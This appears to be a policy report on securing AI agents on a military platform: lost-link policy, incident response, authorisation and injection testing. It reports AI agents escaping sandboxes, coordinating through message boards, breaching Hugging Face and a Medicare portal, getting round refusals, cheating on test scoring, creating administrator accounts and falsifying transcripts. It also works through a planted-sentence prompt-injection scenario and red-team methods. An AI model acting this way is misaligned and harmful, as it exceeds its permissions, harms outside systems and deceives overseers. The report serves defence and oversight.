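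Under NIST's model, an enforcement point that receives no response cannot open a new session. Sandjaja and colleagues cite earlier warnings that central authentication and enforcement can become a single point of failure. Agentic-ZTA refuses every request if none of its core agents responds. Its designers had battlefields in mind but did not test it under jamming or data loss.

| Response to a lost link | What the agent can still do | Main danger |
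|---|---|---|
| Cached policy | Everything the last policy allowed | Headquarters cannot tell the unit about withdrawn access |
| Reduced rights | Read local data and write drafts, while messages and changes wait | Urgent work may wait too long |
| Shutdown | Nothing | An enemy can stop the agents by jamming the link |

Relying on cached policy keeps the most work going during an outage, but the policy becomes less reliable by the hour. If headquarters withdrew the agent's access one hour into a 12-hour outage, a hijacked agent making two calls a second could make 79,200 more calls before the link returned. An enemy who had already taken over an agent would therefore have a reason to jam the link. Shutting agents down during an outage would also give the enemy a reason to jam it, since the battalion would lose its agents just when its staff were busiest.

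If only headquarters can renew an agent's five-minute credential, losing the link effectively shuts the agent down within five minutes, regardless of the written policy. A local issuing service avoids this, but anyone who captures its server could create valid credentials. Headquarters would need to be able to reject every credential from that service once it learned of the capture.

MeriTalk reported that Judson Walker of the network company Versa Networks recommends controlling policy centrally and enforcing it close to the equipment, including devices far from an agency's main systems. For the battalion, that would mean a local decision point with a signed copy of the policy. The best default there is to reduce the agent's rights. The officer's agent could still read the reports and draft the summary, and she could carry it to her commander herself. Parts orders and messages to other units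 would wait unless a named officer approved each one.

The signed policy also needs an expiry date, after which the agent shuts down. The right period depends on the mission and on how much damage the agent could do. An agent that only reads manuals might run for a week, while one that orders engines might run for a few hours. When the link returns, the server should pass attestation and send its logs before it releases any waiting actions. The decision point should then check each one against the current policy, because the officer may have lost her authority, or the agent may have lost its approval, while the battalion was cut off.

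## Stopping an agent and finding out what it did

When a check catches an agent doing something wrong, someone has to stop the agent and work out what it has already done. The best evidence of how hard this is comes from 2026, when OpenAI's agents repeatedly reached outside systems without authorisation. The company was training or testing them, often without the safeguards on its public products. According to The Decoder, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

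### The breach at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they shared an internal, internet-connected service for installing software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents that were meant to work separately used this service as a message board and then to get out of their sandboxes. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

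OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop them.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw or did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders of the July response did not know about it |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to the agents, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | The agents carried on for another week |
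| 5–7 July | Responders revoked credentials and rebuilt the service, and tests resumed | Agents were back on the internet on 8 July |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, responders stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face | The breach had been over for about six days |
| 23 July | Staff reported that they had shut down everything using that family of models | They found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July |

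Several zero-trust controls failed. Many agents used the same credential, so OpenAI could not cut off one without affecting the others. That credential already let the agents write to the service, so they could build their first message board without exploiting a software flaw. The service was an implicit trust zone with wider network access than the sandboxes it served. The agents got into Hugging Face partly by using working credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. Credentials bound to their owners' devices would have been much harder to misuse.

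METR's investigation did not cover how OpenAI detected or responded to the incident, so the table relies almost entirely on the company's own account. Its account of the missed warnings is fairly credible, because OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate them. Its claim that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach deserves more caution, because the company improved that monitoring after studying this incident.

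### The Medicare portal and the US government sites

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal refused some of the agent's requests and the agent found a way around the refusals. It reached public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. Authorisation at the resource failed, because the portal, an old system, carried out instructions from a visitor with no account or password. Nothing on OpenAI's side stopped the agent from looking for another way in after a refusal.

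The response was even slower than in the Hugging Face case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email the Australian agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

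OpenAI's agents also behaved unexpectedly on US government sites over the summer. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that agents found developer keys for government data at the Department of Education, though they gathered only public information. In another case, agents exceeded their instructions by copying public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and posting it elsewhere. By OpenAI's account, relayed in The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, they used no SEC credentials and changed nothing. The SEC's access controls therefore had nothing to block. OpenAI lacked an outbound rule that would let agents read websites but not post to them. The Education Department case suggests that the keys there would work for anyone who found them.

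Transluce, a research lab, reported a failed attempt to hack an Education Department site and unexpected activity on other federal and state sites, but it could not tie all of this to OpenAI. When a visiting agent has no identity of its own, a site's owner has little information for tracing it. The developer may also not tell the owner promptly. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about agents that had used the wiki as a message board.

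None of these accounts describes an incident on GenAI.mil or another military generative AI platform. This is only weak evidence that no such incident has happened, because the accounts cover a developer's own training and testing, and the department might classify an incident on its networks.

### From alarm to restart

Suppose the supply officer's agent has just emailed the readiness list to the outside address. Earlier in the same run, it handed its parts queries to the parts agent, which can also place orders. The table gives a suggested way to divide the decisions, with times that suit an agent that can send messages or change records.

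| Step | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Monitoring software, with a duty officer for unclear alarms | Before the call goes out, if possible |
| Suspend the agent | Software or the duty officer | Seconds |
| Revoke credentials | Identity administrators, under a standing order | Minutes |
| Isolate what it touched | Network defenders and data owners | Within an hour |
| Preserve records | The investigator | Before anyone rebuilds or deletes anything |
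| Undo its actions | Data owners, and the commander for operational matters | Hours, starting with whatever people are about to act on |
| Restart | The official who accepted the system's risk | Once someone has found the cause and tested the repair |

An alarm is useful only if the person who receives it understands what it means and has the authority to act. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the right activity but let it continue. The company now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. For the most serious alarms, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is a sensible default, but a fast agent can make thousands of calls in that hour.

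*Suspend.* Suspending an agent blocks its tool calls but keeps its memory and files for the investigator. The suspension has to apply to the agent's register number, because if only the current run were stopped, the officer's agent could start again at five the next morning. If the model may be at fault, the platform must be able to suspend every agent that uses it. OpenAI is building tools to halt test runs by agent, task or type of work. Such tools depend on a complete list of what is running, as the version OpenAI found on 29 July shows.

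A database that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will accept a revoked token until it expires. The database therefore has to check a list of revoked tokens, or the gateway has to refuse the agent's calls. The administrator must also follow the delegation chain and revoke the tokens that the agent passed on. The parts agent may still have an order waiting under its own credential, so someone has to check its queue too. An agent may also have created new ways to access the system. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created.

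*Isolate.* The report with the planted sentence is still in the shared folder, where another unit's agent could read it. The folder's owner should quarantine it, and the platform should use its logs to find every agent that has opened it. Material an agent leaves behind can be as dangerous as the text that misled it. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access.

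Cleaning up after an agent can destroy evidence. OpenAI's responders saved the package service's storage before they rebuilt it in July. But the rebuild also wiped the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and at the time the company did not understand what the board meant for containment. The investigator should copy the agent's memory, instructions, queued work and logs as soon as the agent is suspended, and keep the copies where no agent can reach them.

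A database owner can undo a change to a record by restoring an earlier version, provided that nobody has since made a legitimate change that the restoration would erase. Other actions cannot be undone. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes an AI assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list to get its user a place and could not put the customer back. The officer cannot recall the email either. Her commander has to assume that an adversary knows which vehicles are out of service and decide whether that changes his plans. If the agent also sent him a false summary, he needs to hear about that first, before he acts on it.

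The officer and her commander will want the agent back quickly, so neither should decide alone whether to restart it. OpenAI's tests resumed on 7 July, after responders had fixed the flaws they knew about, and agents got out by another route the next day. Before the supply officer's agent runs again, someone should give the repaired version the same planted sentence, in several wordings, and confirm that the email is not sent.

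### Automatic shutdown

People cannot carry out the early steps fast enough. Nitin Pillai of the security company Appgate said at a December event that analysts who investigate alerts by hand may be too slow to prevent data theft, MeriTalk reported. He named the inability to disable a compromised agent quickly as one of three main gaps in current deployments. Appgate is developing an automatic kill switch that quarantines agents when they depart from their normal behaviour. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but the supply officer's case supports it because the theft took only two calls.

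An automatic shutdown also acts on false alarms. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *H* the harm if a misbehaving agent continues, and *D* the harm of stopping one that is working properly. Shutting down does less harm on average when

p × H > (1 − p) × D, or H / D > (1 − p) / p.

In the earlier calculation, when a detector watched only calls that sent data or changed records, about one alarm in three was real, so shutdown is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is more than twice the harm of a needless stop. When the same detector watched every call, fewer than one alarm in 100 was real, and the harm prevented would have to be at least 100 times as great as the harm of a needless stop. Commanders cannot measure these harms precisely, but they can usually tell which of the two ratios a system is closer to.

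If the platform stops the morning-summary agent needlessly, the officer has to read 40 reports herself, so the platform should stop that agent automatically, even on a doubtful alarm. But stopping an agent that directs fuel convoys during an operation could leave vehicles stranded. Pillai accepted that organisations could keep a person in charge of shutdowns for mission-critical systems.

The gateway could restrict the agent without shutting it down. It could hold a suspicious call and let the others continue, or limit the agent to reading and drafting while a duty officer investigates. The unit should decide beforehand what happens if the duty officer does not answer. OpenAI is working on software that ends a test when nobody responds to an alert. That suits a test, but a better default for the fuel agent might be to keep convoys on their last approved routes and refuse any changes.

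An enemy who knows that unusual behaviour triggers a shutdown could plant text to cause one. A unit that relies on an agent for a mission therefore needs another way to do the work, and staff who have practised it.

### What the record must contain

ASD (2026) wants organisations to be able to review, audit and, where necessary, reverse their agents' actions. This requires a record that lets an investigator separate the agent's actions from its user's. The table lists the minimum that record should contain, with example entries from the morning of the theft.

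| What to record | Entry for the supply officer's agent |
|---|---|
| What started the run | The five o'clock schedule; no card login by the officer |
| Agent's number, version and run label | Registered agent, approved version, that day's run |
| The user's instructions | Summarise the maintenance reports for the commander |
| Everything the agent read, with its source and order | 40 reports, one with the planted sentence |
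| Every proposed call, with its details and the decision | Query for the readiness list, allowed; email to an outside address, allowed |
| Approvals, and what the screen showed | None requested |
| Handovers to other agents, signed by both | Parts queries passed to the parts agent |
| Results, and the state of any record before a change | Copies of both emails; no records changed |
| Who edited each source, and when | The account that added the sentence, the previous afternoon |

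The agent sent the list, probably because of the planted sentence. The outside address first appears in a report, and the query and the email come after it. If the officer had sent the list herself, the mail server would show her own login and no agent run. If she had told the agent to send it, the order would appear among her instructions.

The last row guards against an officer who wants to leak the list, since she could write the sentence into a report herself and blame the agent. Only the report's editing history would link her to the sentence. That history identifies only the account used, so a stolen password would lead the investigator to the wrong mechanic.

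The agent must not keep this record itself. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although always on a small scale. The gateway, the database and the mail server should each write their own log so that the investigator can compare them. If the agent's transcript shows one email and the mail server's log shows two, the server's log is more reliable.

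An investigator also should not depend on the model's written reasoning. It can suggest why an agent acted, but it may be incomplete, and a new model may provide less of it. In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI how technical changes to its Astra model would affect records of its agents' actions and reasoning, and said the company had acknowledged that the model would be harder to monitor. A more reliable test is to rerun the agent in a sandbox, several times with the planted sentence and several times without it.

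A complete record is also slow to read. METR's three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They spent six days at OpenAI and an estimated $400,000 in computing credits, and still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The record in the supply officer's case is tiny by comparison, but it would be much larger if a planted sentence reached 500 agents.

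### Whether intent matters

Stanton told Harper that intent makes no difference to the defences. He also called the Hugging Face incident "eye-opening" and said it had fully reinforced the Pentagon's approach, although he recognised that it was "not intentionally nefarious".

The evidence supports him when the agent is outside the network. The flaw in the Medicare portal would have let in a human thief as easily as an agent looking for statistics, and the same repair keeps out both. OpenAI reached a similar view after its own incident and wrote that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". It still relies on least privilege, segmentation and strong authentication, with several independent controls for each purpose, since any one may fail.

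The claim is weaker for an agent that is already inside with valid credentials. Stanton spoke of preventing a system from "gaining access into the environment", but an agent on GenAI.mil has that access from the start. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told the audience at the December event that agencies might be deploying "the most dangerous insider threat you're ever going to face". Lou Eichenbaum, a former Interior Department chief information officer who now works for a security vendor, offers a better starting point in GovCIO Media & Research's *Cyber Experts Highlight Zero Trust’s Role Against AI Threats*. He extends the tenet of presuming breach to agents, advising agencies to assume that "someone has breached the network or poisoned your agent".

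Some defences against human insiders depend on intent. Armed forces vet people for divided loyalties and deter them with the threat of prison, but neither method works on a language model. Asking an agent to respect its limits is not a dependable substitute. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models might not have considered what they did to be cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the transcripts published in August show that some agents reasoned that the attack was probably unauthorised and joined in anyway.

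The cause also determines how much the responders have to shut down. If a planted sentence misled the supply officer's agent, they should look for every agent that read the same report. If the model tends to break rules when a task is difficult, every agent on that model is suspect, whatever it has read. If the officer caused the incident deliberately, they should suspend her account and all her agents. The duty officer cannot know at five in the morning which explanation is right, so the first suspension has to be broad enough to cover all three. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate what caused the most serious ones.

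## Testing the platform and authorising it to operate

No system may run on a defence network until a senior "authorising official" has accepted its risks by granting an authority to operate (ATO). An official can examine one platform in depth, but GenAI.mil also runs at least 100,000 agents that its users built afterwards. Most of the risk described so far comes from what those agents can read and do.

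### What an authorisation covers

For years the department reached an ATO through its Risk Management Framework (RMF), which works roughly like this.

1. The team that owns the system rates the harm that would follow if its data leaked, changed or became unavailable.
2. The team selects security controls to match, such as encrypted storage or login with a smart card.
3. It puts the controls in place. A system in an authorised cloud inherits many of them from the provider.
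4. An assessor tests the controls and reports the gaps.
5. The authorising official grants the ATO, grants it with conditions, or refuses it.
6. The team monitors the system and reports changes.

Edwards reports that Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this can take up to two years, long enough for a model to be out of date before anyone uses it. Congress had already tried to speed up the process in the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes that Section 1521 sets mandatory timelines for officials who authorise cloud services.

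An IL5 authorisation is a separate and narrower decision about the cloud service that holds the data. It doesn't mean that the department will use the service or that the model will behave as intended. For example, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) states that the government authorised Anthropic's Claude for IL4 and IL5 work in June 2025, but GenAI.mil never hosted it. It also records as undisputed that language models can depart from their developers' goals, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision.

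### Agents built on an authorised platform

The IL5 authorisation covers the servers that would run the supply officer's agent and store its 40 reports. The assessors had finished before she wrote the agent's instructions, chose its tools and decided who could edit the reports, so the authorisation does not cover those choices or the effect of combining a parts database with an email function.

Reviewing every agent separately would be impractical. Assuming one working day per review, 100,000 reviews would occupy about 450 people for a year. The authorising official could instead approve types of agent. Agents that only draft text for their owner might need no individual review, while agents that read internal databases would have to follow a tested template. Agents that can send messages or change records would each need their own evidence. The platform would enforce these categories. If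 someone added an email tool to a drafting agent, the platform would block the agent until it passed the stricter tests.

This amounts to an ATO with conditions, which *Establishing an Agentic AI Cybersecurity & Defense Organization in Department Of War* (Medgyessy, 2026) also recommends for AI systems. Medgyessy wants officials to adopt a "Yes If" culture and to consider the harm of delaying a useful system as well as the harm of approving a weak one. He works for Amazon Web Services, which sells agent software to the department and gains from quick approvals.

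Officials may soon share authorisations more widely. On 27 October 2026 Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, ordered a study of commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports that the study will consider a common authorisation, or one that components accept from each other. Sharing would save a lot of repeated work, but any gap in the original assessment would affect every component that relied on it. A shared authorisation should therefore state which types of agent the assessors tested.

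### Overlays and continuous authorisation

The department's zero-trust overlays map its 152 activities to the controls that assessors already test. An overlay adds to or adjusts a standard list of controls for a particular purpose. Resnick, of the Pentagon's zero-trust office, said the earlier controls "weren't good enough to describe zero trust", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *New Zero Trust Overlays Codify DOD Cybersecurity Strategy*. A team can use the mapping to look up the controls behind an activity, such as denying users by default, compare them with its latest test results and list the gaps.

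George Lamb, the department's director of cloud and software modernisation, said the overlays let officials quickly determine that 70% to 90% of the controls are in place. The remaining controls probably include much of what matters most on an agent platform. None of the activities in the overlays mentions agents, so a perfect score would not show that anyone had tested an agent's instructions or memory.

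The Department of War has also announced a successor to the RMF, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which promises a "continuously monitored, and actively defended environment". It has ten tenets and five phases, beginning with design and build, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*. An assessor may meet both frameworks. In June 2026, *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* (Hochenberg, 2026) described an Army team that was still working from RMF test results.

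Continuous authorisation replaces a periodic approval with one that lasts only while the system stays within agreed limits. For the officer's type of agent, the limits might be passing a monthly injection test, using no unreviewed tools, and allowing revocation within 30 seconds. If an agent broke any of these limits, its authorisation would lapse until someone had repaired and retested it.

Medgyessy would require reauthorisation after major model updates. It is hard to decide which updates are major, since a change the vendor considers minor may make the model more likely to follow instructions planted in the text it reads. It is safer to run a short set of tests after every update and use the results to decide whether to reauthorise. The choice of measurements matters just as much, because patch levels and failed logins would both have looked normal on the morning the readiness list was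 leaked.

### What is binding

The fiscal 2026 NDAA became law on 18 December 2025. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), Congress gave the department 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to put in place a cybersecurity policy for all its AI. The policy must specifically address prompt injection, model tampering, data leakage and supply-chain attacks, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The department also had to give Congress a review of its AI security by 31 August. It is unclear whether the department met either deadline.

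AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) shows that the department must write a security framework for companies that develop, deploy, store or host its AI, then impose it by amending its purchasing rules or by similar action. Congress set no deadline and told the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Vendors on GenAI.mil have no new duty under the section until the department acts.

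Section 1533 requires a team to assess AI models across the department. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) gives June 2026 as the date for setting up the team and June 2027 for its assessment framework, which must include testing procedures and security requirements. Components would then have about three months to use the framework before the zero-trust deadline.

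The most concrete rule now in force is a Pentagon software instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. It requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified and requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to security-critical functions. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* adds that components developing proprietary software may use only AI services built to the department's AI security requirements and formally authorised. The components' contracts must bar vendors from training public models on government data and must allow audits. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that components must also verify performance benchmarks before deploying an AI capability and monitor them afterwards.

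If a programmer in the supply officer's unit asks a model to write a script that reads a mailbox, this instruction covers the code. The instruction less clearly covers an agent she builds in the portal by describing it in ordinary language.

| Rule | Force in early December 2026 | Use to an assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1512, AI security policy | Binds the department | A basis for demanding injection tests |
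| Section 1513, supplier security | Binds the department; reaches suppliers through later rules | Little until those rules exist |
| Section 1532, banned AI | Binds the department, with waivers | Excludes DeepSeek and AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Section 1533, model assessment | Binds the department; framework due June 2027 | Future test standards |
| Software instruction | Binds components | Records of models and versions, code review, benchmarks |
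| "Unbiased AI" contract guidance | Mandatory, with wording that components may adapt | A way to obtain vendors' evaluation results |
| Five Eyes guidance on agents | Advice | A list of risks to test |

The contract guidance concerns political neutrality and accuracy, not security. It still helps because buyers can ask vendors about a model's training, evaluations and safeguards, as MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* explains. For fiscal 2027, the House Armed Services Committee has proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which would be binding only if Congress enacts it.

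None of the sections in the table specifies how often an agent may fail an injection test, so the authorising official has to choose a figure and defend it.

### Attack, injection and revocation tests

In a *purple-team* assessment, attackers (the red team) and defenders (the blue team) work together. For the supply officer's agent, the attackers would plant a sentence in a report and tell the defenders when the agent was about to read it. Both teams would then compare what happened with what the defenders' screens showed. If the gateway blocked the email but raised no alarm, they would fix the alarm and run the attack again. An ordinary red-team exercise might have recorded only that the attack failed. In January 2026 DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon was looking to automate parts of purple-team assessments with AI.

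According to MeriTalk, Alex Hornberger, a technical director at DISA, warned in December that scheduled red-team exercises can turn into compliance drills and show only a snapshot. He wants continuous testing. Some tests should be unannounced, because defenders who know the date will watch more closely than usual. In Section 1507, Congress barred the Secretary from eliminating certain red teams without a formal certification to Congress.

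Injection tests should cover each type of agent separately, using its real tools and current model. Testers plant hostile sentences, varying the wording, the field and the kind of document. They record whether the model proposed a forbidden tool call and whether the system carried it out. If the model often proposes the call and the gateway always blocks it, the system is weaker than the final result suggests, because it relies entirely on the gateway.

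To test revocation, an administrator withdraws an agent's access during a long task. The testers then count how many calls still succeed at the database and the mail server, where a cached token may keep working after the gateway has cut the agent off. The test also has to cover any agent that received delegated authority, any queued order, and any run scheduled for later.

### How many clean trials are enough

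If an agent obeys a planted sentence with probability *p* on each trial, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of completing 300 independent trials without a failure, and an agent that fails more often has a smaller chance. So 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. For any large number of trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at that confidence level is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

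| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Allowing one failure raises the number of trials needed to support a failure rate below 1% to 473, and the testers have to choose that number before they start. If the team fixes a fault, it has to retest the agent on a fresh set of sentences, because the repaired agent may have been tuned to the original 300.

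A 1% attack success rate is also too high for an agent that might read the same planted sentence every morning. To keep the chance of at least one successful attack over 100 mornings below 5%, the rate must be about 0.05% or less, which takes roughly 5,800 trials without a successful attack to support. Automation makes testing on this scale practical. With 20 types of agent, three vendors' models and 300 trials for each pairing, a platform would need 18,000 runs. If each run took a minute, ten machines would finish in 30 hours.

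The calculation assumes that real attacks resemble a random draw from the test sentences, but an attacker who adapts does not choose at random. Suppose an attack has 10,000 possible wordings, of which 20 always work and the rest never do. The average success rate is 0.2%, and 300 random trials would miss all 20 about 55% of the time. An attacker who keeps trying until one works can then reuse it with a 100% success rate. More random trials would give a better estimate of the 0.2% average, but not of this attacker's success rate.

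Two other tests account better for attackers who adapt. Skilled testers can attack the agent with a fixed budget of attempts, see the result of each one, and report how much effort their first success took. Testers can also assume that the attack on the model has succeeded and replace the model with a script that makes the forbidden calls, much as Muruaga did. If the gateway blocks the script's email to an outside address, rewording the planted sentence will not get the email sent. The attacker would have to find a harmful action that the rules allow.

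### Evidence for one agent

An assessor could demand the following before approving a version of the supply officer's agent that is allowed to read one folder and the parts table and to write only to her commander. The numbers are suggestions that the authorising official should adjust to the harm the agent could cause.

| Evidence | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Register entry | Every field is complete, and the named owner confirms that she answers for the agent |
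| Fingerprint of instructions and tools | Changing one word stops the next run |
| Scripted forbidden calls | The system refuses every query for the readiness list and every email to another address |
| Injection trials on the current model | 300 fresh planted reports lead to no forbidden action |
| Adaptive attack | Skilled testers cause no forbidden action in 1,000 attempts with feedback |
| Accuracy without an attack | A person checks 300 vehicle entries and finds no broken vehicle listed as ready |
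| False summaries under attack | The commander has seen examples and accepted the remaining risk in writing |
| Revocation | No call succeeds more than 30 seconds later, and the agent does not start the next morning |
| Alarm | The duty officer learns of a blocked email within five minutes and can suspend the agent |
| Logs | An investigator who knows nothing of the test traces the email to the planted sentence within an hour |
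| Change of model | The platform will not run the agent on an untested version |
| Working without the agent | Staff produce the summary by hand on time |

The condition on false summaries differs from the others because no technical control in the design rules them out. Passing this condition records that the person who relies on the summary knows about the problem. If the commander will not accept the risk, someone has to keep checking the summaries against the reports.

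### Automating the assessment

Evidence of this kind takes time to collect, and the department hopes AI can do more of the paperwork. Edwards reports that the department is piloting agents for parts of the ATO process. Stanley said generative AI could do many compliance tasks that now require people to "type out massive pages of documents".

Over five months, a team at the Army's Communications-Electronics Command matched the 91 target-level activities to the thousands of small test items in the RMF. It then built a tool with two agents. One assesses whether a system complies, based on its existing test results. If the system does not comply, the other identifies the gaps and cites the relevant policies. Hochenberg reports that in a pilot on the Army Food Management Information System, the tool finished in about five minutes, compared with a week for a human expert, and was 89% accurate.

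The Army's account lacks the detail needed to interpret the other 11%. If the figure refers to the 91 activities, about ten verdicts were wrong. If it refers to the test items beneath them, there could be hundreds of errors. The direction of the errors matters even more, because a false pass hides a weakness, while a false gap wastes an afternoon of someone's time. As described, the tool's design makes false passes more likely to go unnoticed, because the second agent investigates only what the first has marked as non-compliant.

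Suppose a system meets 70 of the 91 activities and misses 21, and the tool misjudges 11% of each group. The tool would report about eight gaps that do not exist, and about two of its roughly 65 passes would be activities the system misses. An expert who rechecked ten of those passes at random would have a 71% chance of finding neither error.

On that evidence, the tool can help a team prepare for an assessment but should not determine the result. An expert could use the time it saves to recheck every passing result for the activities whose failure would do the most damage, such as denying access by default. One pilot on a food-management system is also weak evidence of how the tool would perform on an AI platform. The tool also relies on earlier test results, so it will repeat any mistakes in them.

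A compliance agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, as are the agents it may help to authorise. It reads documents written by the team under assessment, and a test report could contain a hidden instruction to record a pass. The compliance agent therefore needs its own injection tests.

### When a model changes

The evidence for an agent applies to the model that the testers used, and GenAI.mil offers models from three vendors.

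| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Vendor updates the model | Injection trials, adaptive attack, accuracy, refusals of legitimate work |
| Another vendor's model replaces it | All of the above, plus the form of its tool calls, logs, alarms, data terms and IL authorisation |
| Owner rewrites the instructions | Accuracy, plus injection trials for any agent that can send or change something |
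| Someone adds a tool or data source | Permissions, forbidden combinations, injection trials |
| Administrators change the gateway or identity system | Scripted forbidden calls, revocation, logs |

Refusals are on the list because a model can fail by declining legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, used the commercial version of Claude instead of the one adapted for government, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Test results from a commercial product also may not apply to its government version. According to the court order on Claude, the commercial version had safeguards that could intervene when they detected harmful activity, while the government version had a monitor that recorded risk scores but could not intervene.

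### The order to remove Anthropic's products

A component may also lose a model for reasons unrelated to testing, as happened in the dispute over Claude's terms of use. In talks that began in autumn 2025, Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions the department objected to. It kept the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, saying Claude was not safe or reliable enough for either. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other vendors had raised no such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

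In early March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the department's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days.

The courts have reached different conclusions about the two designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled against the designation made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it due process, and that the company did not meet that law's definition of a risk. She left the department free to choose another vendor by lawful means. Michael said afterwards that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply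 chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority held that the law covers a supplier that may "manipulate" how a product works, whatever its motive. It also found that the removal resulted from the contract dispute, not the company's public statements. The dissenting judge thought this reading of the law too broad because it would let the government designate any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked.

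Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued from the court's record in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the rehearing. The second designation stands for now, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to keep complying with it. A component whose staff had read only the August ruling might have reinstalled Claude by mistake.

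In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic had no backdoor access to Claude once it was running in a national security system. The majority in the Washington case was concerned with how the company might design the model to prevent uses the department considered necessary. Any vendor, even one that cannot access the copy it has delivered, can still decide how the next version behaves, so each version needs its own tests.

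Removing a model within 180 days requires a lot of testing. Suppose a component has 60 types of agent on a withdrawn model, and each takes one team two weeks to move and retest. Five teams would need 24 weeks to do this work, which is nearly all of the 180 days. A component can reduce the rush by keeping a second vendor's model tested for its most important agents, but it then has to run those agents' tests on both models.

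### Progress towards the 2027 deadline

Public evidence on the department's progress is limited. MeriTalk reports that Greg Bird, a deputy associate director at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, said in November 2026 that 20 of 24 major defence IT programmes had begun adopting zero trust as of 2025. Having begun is a low standard, and the figure does not show how many of the 91 activities any programme had finished.

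More detailed evidence comes from civilian agencies, which follow different guidance and had an earlier deadline. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that 17 of 22 civilian agencies had not fully addressed selected zero-trust planning guidance as of August 2026. Some had not identified all their assets or settled who was responsible for what. These gaps would also prevent a register of agents from working, but the audit did not cover the Pentagon, so it cannot show that the Pentagon has them.

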